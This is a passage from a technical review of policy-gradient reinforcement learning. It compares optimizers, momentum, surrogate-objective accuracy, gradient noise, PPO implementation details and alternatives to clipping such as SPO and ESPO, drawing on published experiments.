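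The proposed explanation is that the unchanged weights received gradients, but the resulting steps were too small to survive rounding. The models store weights in a 16-bit format, in which a weight near 0.02 can change only in jumps of about 0.0001. Adam enlarges the steps for weights with small gradients, so more of them cross the rounding threshold. SGD doesn't, and adding momentum to it made no difference to the number of weights that changed. RMSProp changed even more weights than AdamW.

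Mukherjee and colleagues' explanation of why SGD works is less convincing. They found that the typical gradient size varied 22 times less across parameters in reinforcement learning than in supervised training, and inferred that individual learning rates matter less. But the variation may be smaller only because gradients in reinforcement learning are smaller overall, and the need for individual learning rates depends on relative variation. In their measurements, Adam's effective learning rates still ranged from about 0.1 to 100. RMSProp, which also has individual learning rates, had the best average in four of the six rows.

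### When momentum helps

Their evidence against momentum is that, in reinforcement learning, the current gradient was almost perpendicular to the running average of earlier ones, with a cosine of −0.007. In supervised training, the cosine was 0.997. They suggest the policy changes so much that old gradients stop being useful.

Wang, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Momentum Help in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards?*, offer a different explanation, based on noise. Momentum replaces the current gradient g with a running average, m ← βm + (1−β)g, and the usual β of 0.9 averages over about ten steps. They analyse a simplified problem in which a whole response is one action and the policy follows the natural gradient. As the policy approaches the optimum, its gradients shrink but keep the same direction, so averaging in older, larger gradients lengthens the steps. They prove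 that, with exact gradients, raising β up to a limit always speeds up learning.

With sampled gradients and a fixed momentum coefficient β, the average gain from momentum shrinks in proportion to the learning rate η, while the random variation between runs shrinks only as √η. At small learning rates, a run with momentum therefore beats one without it only about half the time. Raising β as η falls, so that η/(1−β) stays constant, fixes this. In a simulation with ten possible actions and the smallest η tested, the average gain was 0.045 times the random variation with β = 0.9 and 3.8 times with the scaled β.

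They then trained Qwen2.5-32B with GRPO and AdamW, using three seeds for each setting. After 150 steps, accuracy was 44.2% without momentum, 44.3% with the usual β = 0.9 and 46.1% with β = 1 − 10⁻⁹. The usual momentum made almost no difference, as Mukherjee and colleagues had found, but much stronger momentum helped.

A β that close to 1 gives every gradient since the start of the run nearly equal weight, which should have hurt if old gradients had stopped being useful. Noise could also explain the cosine near zero, because noisy gradients are almost perpendicular even when the true gradients agree. The result is weaker evidence about the exact scaling rule, because the two AdamW experiments, on this model and a smaller one, both worked with values of η/(1−β) that differed by a factor of 2,000.

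### A good start and its limits

Ahmadian and colleagues attribute REINFORCE's success to starting from a pretrained model. Such a model puts nearly all of its probability on a few sensible tokens at each position, so its gradients are less noisy and large harmful updates are less likely. They argue that REINFORCE failed on earlier language tasks because the starting policies were random or weak.

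A robot controller trained from scratch has no such advantage. *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023) describes A2C as potentially unstable, sensitive to step size and in need of a lot of data, and the Atari and robot comparisons in earlier sections suggest that PPO's reuse of data helps there. The case against SGD is weaker. In Huo and colleagues' tests on six simulated robots, SGD and Adam each scored higher on three, though both often scored poorly.

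Starting from a good base model isn't always enough for REINFORCE to learn quickly. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* measures a model's *coverage* by the average number of responses it must generate to produce an optimal one. The paper constructs a problem in which the base model needs at most six, but REINFORCE takes exponentially many steps to get close to the best reward. During training, the probability of the optimal response falls almost to zero, even though the average reward keeps rising. This happens even with exact gradients and no shared parameters.

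A small example shows how such a decline can begin. Suppose a model gives the best response, with reward 1, with probability 0.2, and a good response, with reward 0.9, with probability 0.5. The remaining 0.3 is spread thinly over many worthless responses, so the average reward is 0.65. REINFORCE changes each response's score (the number the network converts into a probability) in proportion to the response's probability times its advantage. This product is 0.2 × 0.35 = 0.07 for the best response and 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125 for the good one. The good response's score rises more because the model already chooses it more often, and after a small step the best response is slightly less likely than before.

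A KL penalty towards the base model doesn't solve the problem. The penalty has to be weak enough to let the policy get close to the best reward, and a weak penalty takes effect only after most of the damage is done. Sampling repeatedly from the base model would do much better here. If it gives an optimal response one time in six, 20 attempts include at least one optimal response 97% of the time.

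The paper's solution is a strong KL penalty for moving away from a recent policy, which the algorithm regularly replaces with the current one. If each round is solved exactly, it multiplies each response's probability by e^(cR) and rescales the total to 1, where a larger c means a weaker penalty. The best response's probability then grows relative to that of every worse response, however rare the best response is. With c = 1, one round of the example raises the best response's probability from 0.2 to 0.26. The natural gradient also removes the dependence on current probabilities, so the assumptions in Wang and colleagues' analysis of momentum rule out this problem.

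For policies that are linear in fixed features, the paper proves that a version of PPO with these resets and no clipping avoids the exponential delay. A variant that takes every step on fresh data, and so needs no ratio, has a similar guarantee. Clipping can reduce the number of samples needed when ratios grow large, but in this theory it doesn't replace the penalty. The theorem on REINFORCE concerns one constructed problem, so it can't establish how often the same difficulty occurs in real training.

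## Does the surrogate predict the true return at the step sizes used?

TRPO and PPO choose each update by using old data to predict how it will change the return. They work as intended if an update that raises the surrogate L also raises the true return J. In practice, the steps are far too long for the improvement bound to guarantee this, so researchers have to measure it. The results have been less reassuring than the algorithms' success suggests.

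### Truncation and sampling noise

An update can raise the estimated L and still lower J, mainly because of truncation error or sampling noise. Truncation error is the gap between L and J, which grows with the square of the policy change and remains even with unlimited data. Sampling noise is the gap between L and its estimate from a finite batch. The estimated gain is an average of (r − 1)A, and r − 1 is proportional to the length of a small step, so the noise grows only in proportion to the step. It shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the batch size.

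In the toy problem at θ = 0.4, an estimate of L's slope from one episode with exact advantages has the correct mean, 0.4, and a standard deviation of about 0.99. The table compares the two errors for three steps.

| Step in θ | Gain predicted by L | True gain | Truncation error | Typical noise, 25 episodes | Typical noise, 2,500 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0040 | 0.0038 | 0.0002 | 0.0020 | 0.0002 |
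| 0.1 | 0.040 | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.002 |
| 0.2 | 0.080 | 0 | 0.080 | 0.039 | 0.004 |

With 25 episodes, the truncation error and the sampling noise are equal at a step of 0.1. At a step of 0.01, the noise is ten times the truncation error, so a second-order term would hardly improve the prediction. With 2,500 episodes and a step of 0.1, the truncation error is ten times the noise, and a second-order term would remove most of the total error. A more accurate expansion therefore helps only when batches are large or steps are long. In Tang and colleagues' small random problems, sampling noise hid most of this benefit.

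Errors in the estimated advantages add to both. If the critic's values are consistently wrong, a larger batch does not remove the error, and a shorter step still goes in the wrong direction.

Truncation error doesn't have to be an overestimate. *An operator view of policy gradient methods* (2020) points out that L is not a bound on the return, and derives a related objective that is:

J(π) + Σₛ d(s) Σₐ π(a|s) Q(s,a) log(π′(a|s)/π(a|s))

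This function has the same value and slope as J at the old policy, and if rewards are non-negative it never exceeds J, however far the policy moves. In the toy problem it peaks at exactly θ = 0.5, the best policy. That is partly luck, because adding 1 to every episode's reward moves the peak to 0.43 without changing which policy is best. The agent also has to estimate this bound from samples, so noise can mislead the agent, as it can with L.

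### Gradients from 2,000 samples

The best-known measurements are in *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients* (2018). Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues trained PPO and TRPO agents on three simulated robots (Hopper, Walker2d and Humanoid), using 2,048 time steps per update. At several points in training they froze the policy, estimated the gradient ten times from independent data, and compared the estimates with a reference gradient. For Humanoid, they computed the reference from ten million state-action pairs.

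With about 2,000 pairs, the usual number, the gradient estimates had a low cosine similarity to the reference. Some were perpendicular to it or even pointed slightly backwards. The estimates got worse as training went on, and were somewhat better on Hopper and Walker2d than on Humanoid, the hardest task. The steps the algorithms computed from these estimates were also poor.

This cosine measures only sampling noise. L and J have the same gradient at the old policy when the advantages are exact, so there is no truncation error. The reference used the same formula as the estimates, so a consistent error in the critic would affect both and wouldn't lower the cosine.

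Ilyas and colleagues also tested the critic separately and found that, on Walker2d, the value network fitted its training target well, even on new data, but its predictions differed from the actual returns by about 50%. The target is partly built from the network's own earlier predictions, so a network can match it closely and still be wrong. With 2,000 state-action pairs, using the network as a baseline made the gradient only slightly less noisy than using none. A value function fitted to five million pairs reduced the noise much more. But agents trained with no baseline scored almost ten times lower, so a small improvement in the gradient can greatly improve learning.

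### The same test with more data

Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, repeated the gradient test with a reference from about two million whole trajectories. They used two simulated control tasks, HalfCheetah and the simpler Pendulum, with episodes of 5, 25 or 200 actions. For a batch of B trajectories, the average cosine closely followed

cosine ≈ c / √(1 + ν/B).

Here the noise scale ν is the variance of the gradient estimate from one trajectory, divided by the squared length of the average gradient. The ceiling c is the cosine that an unlimited batch would reach, which is below 1 if the critic biases the estimate.

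GRPO has no critic, so without division by the standard deviation its ceiling should be close to 1. On HalfCheetah with 200 actions per trajectory, its noise scale was about 4,000. The formula then gives a cosine of 0.97 for 65,536 trajectories, 0.45 for 1,024, and 0.05 for ten, which is about 2,000 time steps. The near-zero cosines that Ilyas and colleagues found are therefore about what one would expect from batches that small.

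Wei and colleagues also measured how a critic affects the gradient. On HalfCheetah, PPO's estimates had a lower noise scale than GRPO's in 66 of 90 comparisons, but a lower ceiling in all 90. When PPO relied heavily on its critic, the ceiling fell further during training. A critic can therefore reduce the noise, but it adds a bias that more data cannot remove.

The HalfCheetah policy had only 5,772 parameters, and there is much less evidence about large networks. Wei and colleagues measured gradients in a 3-billion-parameter language model, but only to compare ways of dividing a batch between questions and responses. *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?* found that in language-model PPO, the norm of the policy's estimated gradient shrinks as the batch grows. This suggests that noise is substantial there too, because noise increases the norm and larger batches average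 out the noise.

*Group Policy Gradient* (2025) notes that the gradient estimates of many algorithms, including REINFORCE and PPO, converge to the true policy gradient as the batch grows, if the algorithms take only one step per batch. PPO usually takes many steps per batch, so truncation error can build up even when the batch is huge.

### The surrogate and the return along a real update

Ilyas and colleagues also tested whole updates by plotting L and J around the current policy, along the algorithm's update direction and a random direction. They estimated J at each point from a million state-action pairs.

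| Algorithm | Early in training | Later, about 2,000 samples | Later, several orders of magnitude more samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO | L and J roughly agree | L often rises where J falls | L matches J much more closely along the update |
| PPO | L and J roughly agree | L often rises where J falls | The update still often lowers J |

TRPO's problem seems to be mostly sampling noise, since more data largely fixed it. Ilyas and colleagues also used settings less favorable to TRPO than the original ones. Schulman and colleagues used 50,000 to a million simulator steps per update on their robots, roughly 25 to 500 times as many as Ilyas and colleagues, and set the KL limit δ to 0.01. Ilyas and colleagues searched for limits that performed well and chose values from 0.04 to 0.13. For small steps, truncation error and KL divergence both grow with the square of the policy change, so a limit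 of 0.13 allows about 13 times as much truncation error as 0.01. TRPO's surrogate therefore probably predicted the true return much better in the 2015 experiments.

Noise can't explain the PPO result, because the problem persisted with far more data. Truncation is the most obvious explanation. PPO made ten passes over each batch and has no hard limit on KL divergence, so it may have moved further than TRPO. Bias from the critic is less likely to explain the difference, since both algorithms estimated advantages with the same settings. Another possible cause is that the PPO agents trained on rescaled and clipped rewards while the TRPO agents trained on the original ones, so PPO's surrogate approximated a slightly different return. That probably matters less than the distance moved, but the two effects can't be separated from the plots.

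The plots also come from small networks, with two layers of 64 units. They are good evidence that L can fail badly at ordinary step sizes, but they are examples and don't show how often an update lowered the return.

### Cliffs in the return

A sharp bend in J would make truncation error large even for a short step. In *Cliff Diving* (2022), Sullivan, Terry and colleagues looked for such bends in 27 environments, including simulated robots and Atari games. They estimated the policy gradient from a million time steps and measured the return at points along its direction. They plotted the undiscounted return, partly because Nota and Thomas had proved in 2020 that the usual discounted policy gradient isn't the gradient of any function.

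In almost every environment, they occasionally found cliffs, where the return held steady or rose for a short distance and then dropped sharply. In their follow-up experiment, a drop counted as a cliff only if the return fell by at least half within a distance of 0.04 in weight space and the fall covered at least a quarter of the range of returns in that environment's plot.

A cliff could arise if, for example, a hopping robot goes faster as it leans further forward, until it leans too far and falls, which ends the episode. L uses the states that the old policy visited, so it can include the gain from the extra speed but not the reward lost after the fall. Sullivan and colleagues plotted only J, so it isn't clear how many of their cliffs would be absent from L.

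They then trained A2C and PPO for 2,048 time steps from 12 policies next to cliffs and 12 others, with eight combinations of learning rate and steps per update.

| Algorithm | Change in return near cliffs | Change in return elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| A2C | −8.5% to −0.3% | −0.3% to +4.4% |
| PPO | −0.2% to +0.1% | −0.4% to +0.4% |

Sullivan and colleagues conclude that A2C often falls off cliffs and PPO avoids them. A2C's results suggest that the cliffs are real. But PPO hardly changed the return anywhere, so it may have avoided the cliffs by barely moving, and it also missed the gains that A2C made elsewhere. PPO's results also stayed near zero when the learning rate rose from 0.000001 to 0.5, which is strange because clipping has no effect on the first step of a round and a rate of 0.5 should change almost any network drastically. Sullivan and colleagues call the comparison preliminary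 and leave open which part of PPO was responsible.

### Better policies nearby

Zhang, Deb and Mueller (2025), in *Efficient On-Policy Reinforcement Learning via Exploration of Sparse Parameter Space*, sampled policies near PPO's updates on Ant and Walker2d. They fitted a Gaussian to the weights of ten checkpoints from a single round and drew 100 new policies from it. They ran each new policy for 1,000 episodes, and some beat PPO's own checkpoints.

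This is weaker evidence against the surrogate than it sounds, because about half of all very small random changes to a policy will improve the return unless the policy is already at a local peak. The result shows that PPO missed some possible gains, but not that L pointed the wrong way.

Zhang and colleagues' algorithm, ExploRLer, uses the true return to correct the updates. Every ten rounds, it generates candidate policies around recent checkpoints, runs each for three episodes and continues from the best one. They report significant improvements over PPO and TRPO on complex control tasks. Three episodes give only a very rough estimate of a policy's return, but Zhang and colleagues argue that it is good enough to rank the candidates.

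### Why agents improve anyway

However, Ilyas and colleagues report that their agents kept improving while their gradient estimates were poor.

Averaging explains much of this. A small step whose cosine with the true gradient is 0.05 still raises the return on average, by a twentieth as much as a step of the same length along the true gradient. If the true gradient stays about the same for 100 updates, their noise largely cancels. By Wei and colleagues' formula, the 100 steps together have a cosine of about 0.45, the same as one step from a batch 100 times larger.

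Their language-model results fit this account. They trained a model with 3 billion parameters on mathematics problems using GRPO, with 800 updates per run. Its average test score rose from 20.0% to 40.3% with four responses per update and to 48.3% with 1,024, so 256 times as much data added 8 points. Raising the batch to 4,096 responses brought no further improvement. Some of the early gain may have come from learning to give answers in the required format.

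Averaging works less well for other errors. A biased critic can push the policy in the same wrong direction round after round. Truncation error partly resets, because each round builds a new L around the latest policy, but if an update makes the policy much worse, that worse policy collects the next batch. The reply is therefore convincing for sampling noise when steps are small, but much less so for the PPO updates that lowered the return even with plenty of data. Accepting it also means giving up part of the original case for TRPO, which was that each update should improve the policy.

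### Actual gain divided by predicted gain

After each step, classical trust-region methods compute

ρ = (J(new) − J(old)) / (L(new) − L(old)),

the actual gain divided by the predicted gain, and reject the step if ρ is too small.

In the toy problem, ρ is 0.5 for a step from 0.4 to 0.5, 0 for a step from 0.4 to 0.6, and −1 for a step from 0.4 to 0.8. The check would also have stopped TRPO from stepping back and forth across the peak. TRPO's second update, from 0.469 to 0.540, has a ρ of about −0.15, so a classical method would have rejected it and tried a shorter step.

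appliedAI suggests that TRPO's line search can be understood as rejecting steps whose true increase is too small, but as Schulman and colleagues specify, the search tests L, not J.

ρ is hard to estimate because its numerator, the difference between the average returns of successive batches, is noisy. In the toy problem, one episode's return has a standard deviation of 0.5. For a step from 0.4 to 0.5, which gains 0.02, each batch needs about 5,000 episodes to bring the standard error of the difference down to half the gain. For a step of 0.01, each batch needs about 138,000 episodes to meet the same criterion. The check is least reliable for short steps because the noise in this difference, unlike the noise in L, doesn't shrink with the step.

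A simulator can reduce this noise by running both policies with the same random numbers. In the toy problem, policies with θ = 0.40 and θ = 0.41 then behave identically in 98% of episodes, so their returns in those episodes are equal.

*FERPO* avoids the measurement by adjusting its trust region without data from the new policy. For each state, it samples several actions from the old policy and weights them by how much the new policy should favour them. If a few actions get nearly all the weight, it increases the penalty for moving away from the old policy. This helps keep the two policies close, but like TRPO's line search, it can't detect an update that lowers the return.

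### A measurement that would settle it

None of these studies measures how much each kind of error contributes to a real update. With a simulator, researchers could measure this by estimating the update's gain in four ways, each of which removes one more source of error.

| Estimate of the gain | What separates it from the next estimate |
|---|---|
| Unclipped L, on the training batch | Sampling noise |
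| Unclipped L, on a much larger batch from the old policy | Error in the critic |
| The same, with advantages measured by many rollouts from each state | Truncation |
| J, from many episodes with each policy | – |

The larger batch has to be new data, because PPO passes over its training batch many times and can fit the noise in it. L computed on the training batch therefore tends to overstate the gain.

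The experiment would need hundreds of updates from every stage of training, with small and large networks. If sampling noise accounts for most of the error, larger batches should help most. If the critic's error is large, the remedy would be to improve the value estimates or stop using them. Higher-order terms are worth the noise they add only if truncation causes a large part of the total error.

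Dividing the average actual gain by the average predicted gain would test the claim that errors cancel over many updates. A ratio near 1 would support the claim, even if individual updates varied widely. A ratio near zero would mean that L accounts for little of the agents' progress.

This test should also compare PPO and TRPO updates that move the policy the same KL distance. If PPO's updates still lowered the return while TRPO's raised it, the cause would have to be something other than step size, such as the direction in which PPO's many small steps move the policy.

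## Is it clipping or the implementation that makes PPO work?

PPO agents learn well even though their surrogate often predicts the return badly. This leads to a second dispute, over whether PPO's record is evidence for its objective. A PPO implementation contains much more than the clipped objective. If the rest of the code accounts for most of PPO's performance, PPO's wins over TRPO are weak evidence about the effect of clipping and about whether an objective that is accurate only to first order needs a clip to be usable.

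### Nine additions to the stated algorithm

*Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues) identifies nine additions in OpenAI's standard PPO code that the PPO paper barely describes or leaves out. The corresponding TRPO code had none of them.

| Addition | What it does |
|---|---|
| Value clipping | Applies a PPO-style clip to the value network's training loss |
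| Reward scaling | Divides rewards by the standard deviation of a running discounted sum of rewards |
| Orthogonal initialisation | Starts each layer's weights as an orthogonal matrix, with a scale that depends on the layer |
| Learning-rate annealing | Lowers Adam's learning rate during training, on some tasks |
| Reward clipping | Cuts off rewards outside a range, usually ±5 or ±10 |
| Observation normalisation | Rescales inputs to mean 0 and variance 1 |
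| Observation clipping | Cuts off inputs outside a range, usually ±10 |
| Tanh activations | Uses the hyperbolic tangent between layers |
| Gradient clipping | Shrinks the whole gradient if its norm exceeds 0.5 |

Almost any policy gradient method could use these.

Engstrom and colleagues tested all 16 combinations of the first four additions on Humanoid and Walker2d, with five seeds per setting and the best learning rate for each combination. Reward scaling, initialisation and annealing each made a large difference, and PPO reached its highest scores only with all three. They don't list value clipping among the additions that mattered. They lacked the computing power to test the other five additions in this way.

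### PPO and TRPO with the same additions

They then tested PPO without the additions and TRPO with them. A fifth version was PPO with the additions but without the clip. Each score is an average over at least 80 agents.

| Version | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
| PPO without the additions | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| TRPO | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |
| TRPO with the additions | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
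| PPO without clipping | 2,867 | 2,371 | 831 |

Engstrom and colleagues stress that the implementation additions changed the scores more than the choice of algorithm did, so the usual comparison of standard PPO with plain TRPO does not isolate the effect of the algorithm. In that comparison, PPO beats TRPO by 18% on Walker2d, 23% on Hopper and 38% on Humanoid. When neither algorithm has the additions, PPO loses by 2% on Walker2d and wins by 5% on Hopper and 15% on Humanoid.

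"Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients" also concludes that, once both algorithms use the same code-level additions, the choice between them has no significant effect on reward. Its Humanoid results contradict this. With the additions, TRPO scored 28% more than PPO, and the 95% confidence intervals (979 to 1,083 for TRPO, 785 to 827 for PPO) do not overlap. PPO was 8% ahead on Walker2d and 2% ahead on Hopper, where the difference is too small to distinguish from noise. Both algorithms start from the same first-order objective, so TRPO's advantage on Humanoid has to come from how it takes the step, which uses the curvature of the KL divergence.

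I would not put too much weight on the exact figure of 28%, though.

TRPO's settings came from a search over which additions to use and how to set them, while PPO's came from OpenAI's code. TRPO also got a schedule for its KL limit, as a counterpart to annealing. All the Humanoid scores are low compared with the 5,608 that PPO reached in Gan and colleagues' tests, so this comparison probably covers only the early part of learning.

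Removing the clip lowered PPO's score by 13% on Walker2d, which is more than noise can explain. It lowered the score by 6% on Hopper, where the confidence intervals overlap slightly, and had no effect on Humanoid. Engstrom and colleagues emphasize that PPO without clipping beat PPO without the additions on all three tasks. Because those two versions differ in both the clip and the additions, the result suggests that the additions help more than the clip, but it doesn't show whether the clip helps.

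### Why removing the clip was ruinous in 2017

In the original PPO experiments by Schulman and colleagues, removing the clip lowered the average score from 0.82 to −0.39. Engstrom and colleagues also made ten passes over batches of 2,048 steps, so heavier reuse of data can't explain why the two studies' results differ. The difference probably comes from the learning rate, which Schulman and colleagues set to 0.0003 for every objective and Engstrom and colleagues tuned for each version. The table gives the tuned policy learning rates in units of 0.00001.

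| Version | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 40 | 30 | 15 |
| PPO without the additions | 10 | 17 | 9 |
| PPO without clipping | 7.25 | 6 | 2 |

Without the clip, the best starting learning rate was 5 to 7.5 times lower, though annealing may have lowered some of these rates during training. Adam moves each weight by at most roughly the learning rate per step, so the 320 steps in one round of training with the 2017 settings could move a weight by about 0.1 at a rate of 0.0003, but by only 0.02 at 0.00006. A low learning rate therefore also restrains the policy, though less selectively than the clip does.

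So the two results are compatible. Removing the clip ruins performance at a learning rate that suits clipped PPO, but after retuning it reduces performance by 0–13% on the three tasks tested. Those tasks don't include HalfCheetah, where the unclipped objective failed worst in 2017. Removing the additions also lowered PPO's best learning rate, which suggests that the additions and the clip partly serve the same purpose of making larger steps tolerable.

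### Ratios far outside the limits

Clipping does not keep the probability ratios between 1−ε and 1+ε, which weakens the case that it is essential to PPO. In *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization*, Wang and colleagues set the upper limit to 1.2 and found ratios above 4 on almost all of their tasks.

Clipping a sample removes only that sample's own gradient. The policy uses the same weights for every sample, so gradients from other samples can still push the clipped sample's ratio further outside the clipping range, as can Adam's momentum. Wang and colleagues checked a million samples and found the condition for this outward push in 25% to 45% of cases, depending on the task.

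They also prove that a bounded ratio doesn't imply a bounded KL divergence. Suppose the old policy gives three actions probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the batch contains only the first action. A new policy with probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 has a ratio of exactly 1 on that sample, but the KL divergence is infinite because the third action has become impossible. *Simple Policy Optimization* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) objects that this is an extreme case with a single sample. A large batch would normally contain the other actions too.

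*You May Not Need Ratio Clipping in PPO* (Sun, Kurin and colleagues, 2022) reports measurements of the probability ratios on Ant. With ε = 0.1, the setting that gave PPO its best score, the ratios ranged from 0.007 to 4.48, even though the learning rate fell to zero over training. More passes over each batch widened the range further.

On Humanoid, ratios exceeded PPO's limit under PPO with the additions, PPO without them, and TRPO, which does not limit the ratio. All three still kept the average KL divergence near or below 0.07, the limit that Engstrom and colleagues had set for TRPO. This is possible because the largest ratio in a batch can be far from the typical one. For example, if the mean of a Gaussian policy moves by 0.37 standard deviations, the KL divergence is 0.07. Half of the sampled actions then have ratios between about 0.72 and 1.20, but the largest ratio among 2,048 samples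 is typically about 3.4. A few ratios of 3 or 4 therefore don't show that the trust region has collapsed, though a ratio of 0.007 is harder to explain this way.

The additions also affected the KL divergence, which peaked halfway through training and then fell with them but kept rising without them, even though the objective was the same. Annealing is a likely cause, because smaller steps late in training move the policy less.

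### Problems built to break the clip

Hsu, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2020), in *Revisiting Design Choices in Proximal Policy Optimization*, constructed three small problems on which standard PPO fails.

In one example, the action is a single number, and the reward is random noise unless the action falls between −1.0 and −0.8. PPO with a Gaussian policy finds this range and narrows around it, but after about ten iterations the policy jumps out and doesn't return. As the Gaussian narrows, actions far from its mean produce larger gradients, so one unusual sample can change the policy a lot. Clipping doesn't limit the size of a single step, and once the probability ratios are outside the clipping interval, it removes the gradients that might have reversed the jump. A KL penalty pulls the policy back before it collects the next batch.

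Another problem has 100 separate actions. Half earn nothing, one earns 1, and the rest earn about 0.5. PPO got stuck on the mediocre actions in about half of the runs. When a batch happens to miss the best action, the mediocre ones look good, and the clip lets the optimiser raise each of them by the full factor of 1+ε. After several such rounds, the best action is too rare to turn up. Cutting the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.001 still left failures in 15% of runs, while a KL penalty succeeded in all 20. With 1,000 actions, the KL version found the best one in only about 30% of runs, but clipping managed less than 10%. (Fixed ratio limits also give a rare good action very little room to grow, a problem that *BandPO* (2026) addresses for language models.)

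The remaining problem has a high reward peak at −2 and a lower one at +1. The policy starts as a standard normal distribution, centered at 0, and moves to the lower peak because it is nearer. This is due more to the starting policy than to clipping.

Hsu and colleagues fixed both continuous problems by replacing the bell curve with a Beta distribution, which covers a bounded interval and can start out almost flat. On Humanoid, this change alone doubled PPO's reward after a million steps, a larger effect than any in Engstrom and colleagues' table. With Beta policies, the KL-penalised versions matched or beat clipping on most of the simulated robots.

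These failures don't show up in the usual benchmarks, where the simulated robots have bounded actions and mostly smooth rewards, and the Atari games have at most 18 actions. The failures were found on toy problems, and nobody has shown how often they happen in real applications, but they do show that clipping's advantage over a KL penalty depends on the setting. Hsu and colleagues also found that dividing rewards by a constant worked as well as the elaborate reward scaling in OpenAI's code, so that scaling may do little more than put rewards on a suitable scale.

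### Clipping against a KL penalty in one code base

In Colletti and Holzinger's 2026 experiments, clipping mattered more. Their theorem treats the clip as a KL penalty with a separate coefficient for each sample. To test it, they trained policies with four objectives, running each for a million steps on five seeds. All four used the same code, which included most of the nine additions.

| Task | Clipping | Fixed KL penalty | Adaptive KL penalty |
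|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 1,955 | 2,111 | 2,207 |
| Hopper | 2,598 | 2,616 | 2,236 |
| Walker2d | 3,717 | 3,995 | 3,639 |
| Ant | 2,193 | 16 | 159 |
| Humanoid | 660 | 342 | 553 |

The fourth objective, the per-sample penalty, scored exactly the same as clipping. The two have the same gradient, so their scores had to match. The result therefore confirms the algebra and the code but is not evidence about learning.

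Clipping and the ordinary penalties are about level on the three easier robots, but clipping is far ahead on Ant and Humanoid. Colletti and Holzinger argue that a single coefficient strong enough to restrain a few runaway samples also holds back all the others. That is plausible, but they chose the penalty settings using CartPole, HalfCheetah and Hopper, and then used them on Ant and Humanoid. A score of 16 on Ant with a penalty means that the agent learned almost nothing, which looks more like the result of a badly wrong coefficient than of a slightly worse objective. Tuning the penalty on Ant would be an easy way to settle this.

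### Objectives that push back

If the trouble with clipping is that it stops pushing without ever pushing back, a natural repair is to reverse the slope outside the band. Wang and colleagues did this with what they call a rollback. Xie and colleagues use a smoother version, simple policy optimisation (SPO), which maximises the average of

rA − (|A|/2ε)(r − 1)².

For each sample, the SPO objective peaks at r = 1+ε if the advantage is positive and at r = 1−ε if it is negative. The penalty has zero gradient at r = 1, so SPO is still a first-order objective, and ordinary gradient ascent can maximise it.

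In the toy problem, with θ = 0.4 and ε = 0.2, the SPO objective is 0.4(θ−0.4) − 6.5(θ−0.4)² plus a constant. It peaks at θ = 0.431, where the return is 0.490. The clipped objective peaked at 0.48, with a return of 0.499. SPO takes a smaller step here because its penalty applies to every sample from the start, not only to those that have left the band.

Xie and colleagues compared the two on six simulated robots with policy networks of three and seven layers, using five seeds. They measured the average of |r − 1| over each batch and recorded its highest value during training.

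| | PPO, 3 layers | SPO, 3 layers | PPO, 7 layers | SPO, 7 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks with the higher return | 3 | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| Highest average of \|r − 1\|, lowest task | 0.16 | 0.07 | 113 | 0.16 |
| Highest average of \|r − 1\|, highest task | 3,690 | 0.18 | 4,019 | 0.19 |

With seven layers, SPO's returns were between 1.5 and almost 8 times PPO's. PPO had batch averages of |r − 1| in the thousands, although the expected value under the old policy cannot exceed 2, because it is twice the total variation distance. An average of 3,690 means that the optimiser had greatly increased the probability density of particular actions in the training data.

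Xie and colleagues kept the other settings fixed when they added layers. A deeper network can change its output much more at the same learning rate, so PPO may have needed a lower one. With three layers, PPO's ratios stayed under control on four tasks, and PPO beat SPO on three of them. The experiment is good evidence that SPO tolerates a poor learning rate better than PPO does, but weaker evidence that SPO is the better objective once both are tuned.

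### Dropping the clip altogether

Stopping updates on a batch at the right time seems to matter more than clipping. Sun and colleagues maximise the surrogate L without clipping. After each pass over the batch, they measure the average of |r − 1| and stop the round if it exceeds 0.25. Early stopping policy optimisation (ESPO), as the method is called, clearly beat PPO and TRPO on Ant, Humanoid, HumanoidStandup and Walker2d, with five seeds per task. Adding a KL-based stopping rule to clipped PPO also improved it a lot on four tasks.

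The comparison between ESPO and clipped PPO with early stopping is harder to interpret because their stopping thresholds differ. For a Gaussian policy whose mean shifts, ESPO's threshold of 0.25 on the average |r − 1| corresponds to a KL divergence of about 0.05, while the clipped version stopped at 0.01. ESPO could therefore move its policy roughly twice as far per round, which may explain some of its lead.

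Sun, Ellis and colleagues (2023) claim in *Trust-Region-Free Policy Optimization for Stochastic Policies* that their algorithm, TREFree, needs no trust region. It caps each sample's contribution to the gain, (r − 1)A, at 0.01, whereas PPO's cap is ε|A|, which grows with the advantage. With the fixed cap, an action with an advantage of 1 stops contributing once its probability has risen by 1%, while the probability of an action with an advantage of 0.05 can rise by 20%. TREFree beat PPO and TRPO on every simulated robot except Hopper. It also relied on a learning rate that decayed to zero, which made training more stable.

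TREFree's improvement bound is vacuous for any realistic discount. With exact advantages, the bound subtracts 2γm/(1−γ) from the gain in L, where m is the largest value of |(r − 1)A| over all states and actions. The gain can't exceed m/(1−γ), because the discounted visits add up to 1/(1−γ). The penalty is therefore larger than the gain once γ is above 0.5, and at γ = 0.99 it is at least 1.98 times as large. The bound behind ESPO fails above γ = 0.5 for a similar reason, so support for both methods has to come from their experiments.

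### Stepping past the clipped solution

In *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization*, Tan, Toledo and colleagues (2024) asked whether PPO ends each round in the right place. Their method, outer-PPO, runs a normal PPO round and then multiplies the total change in the weights by a factor σ. Setting σ = 1 gives standard PPO.

The experiments used an unusually careful baseline, with 600 tuning trials per task and 64 fresh seeds for the final comparison. Scaling the update by σ improved results by 5% to 10% on Brax, a set of simulated robots, and on Jumanji, a varied set of decision problems, but not on MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games. The best σ ranged from 0.5 to 2.3 across tasks.

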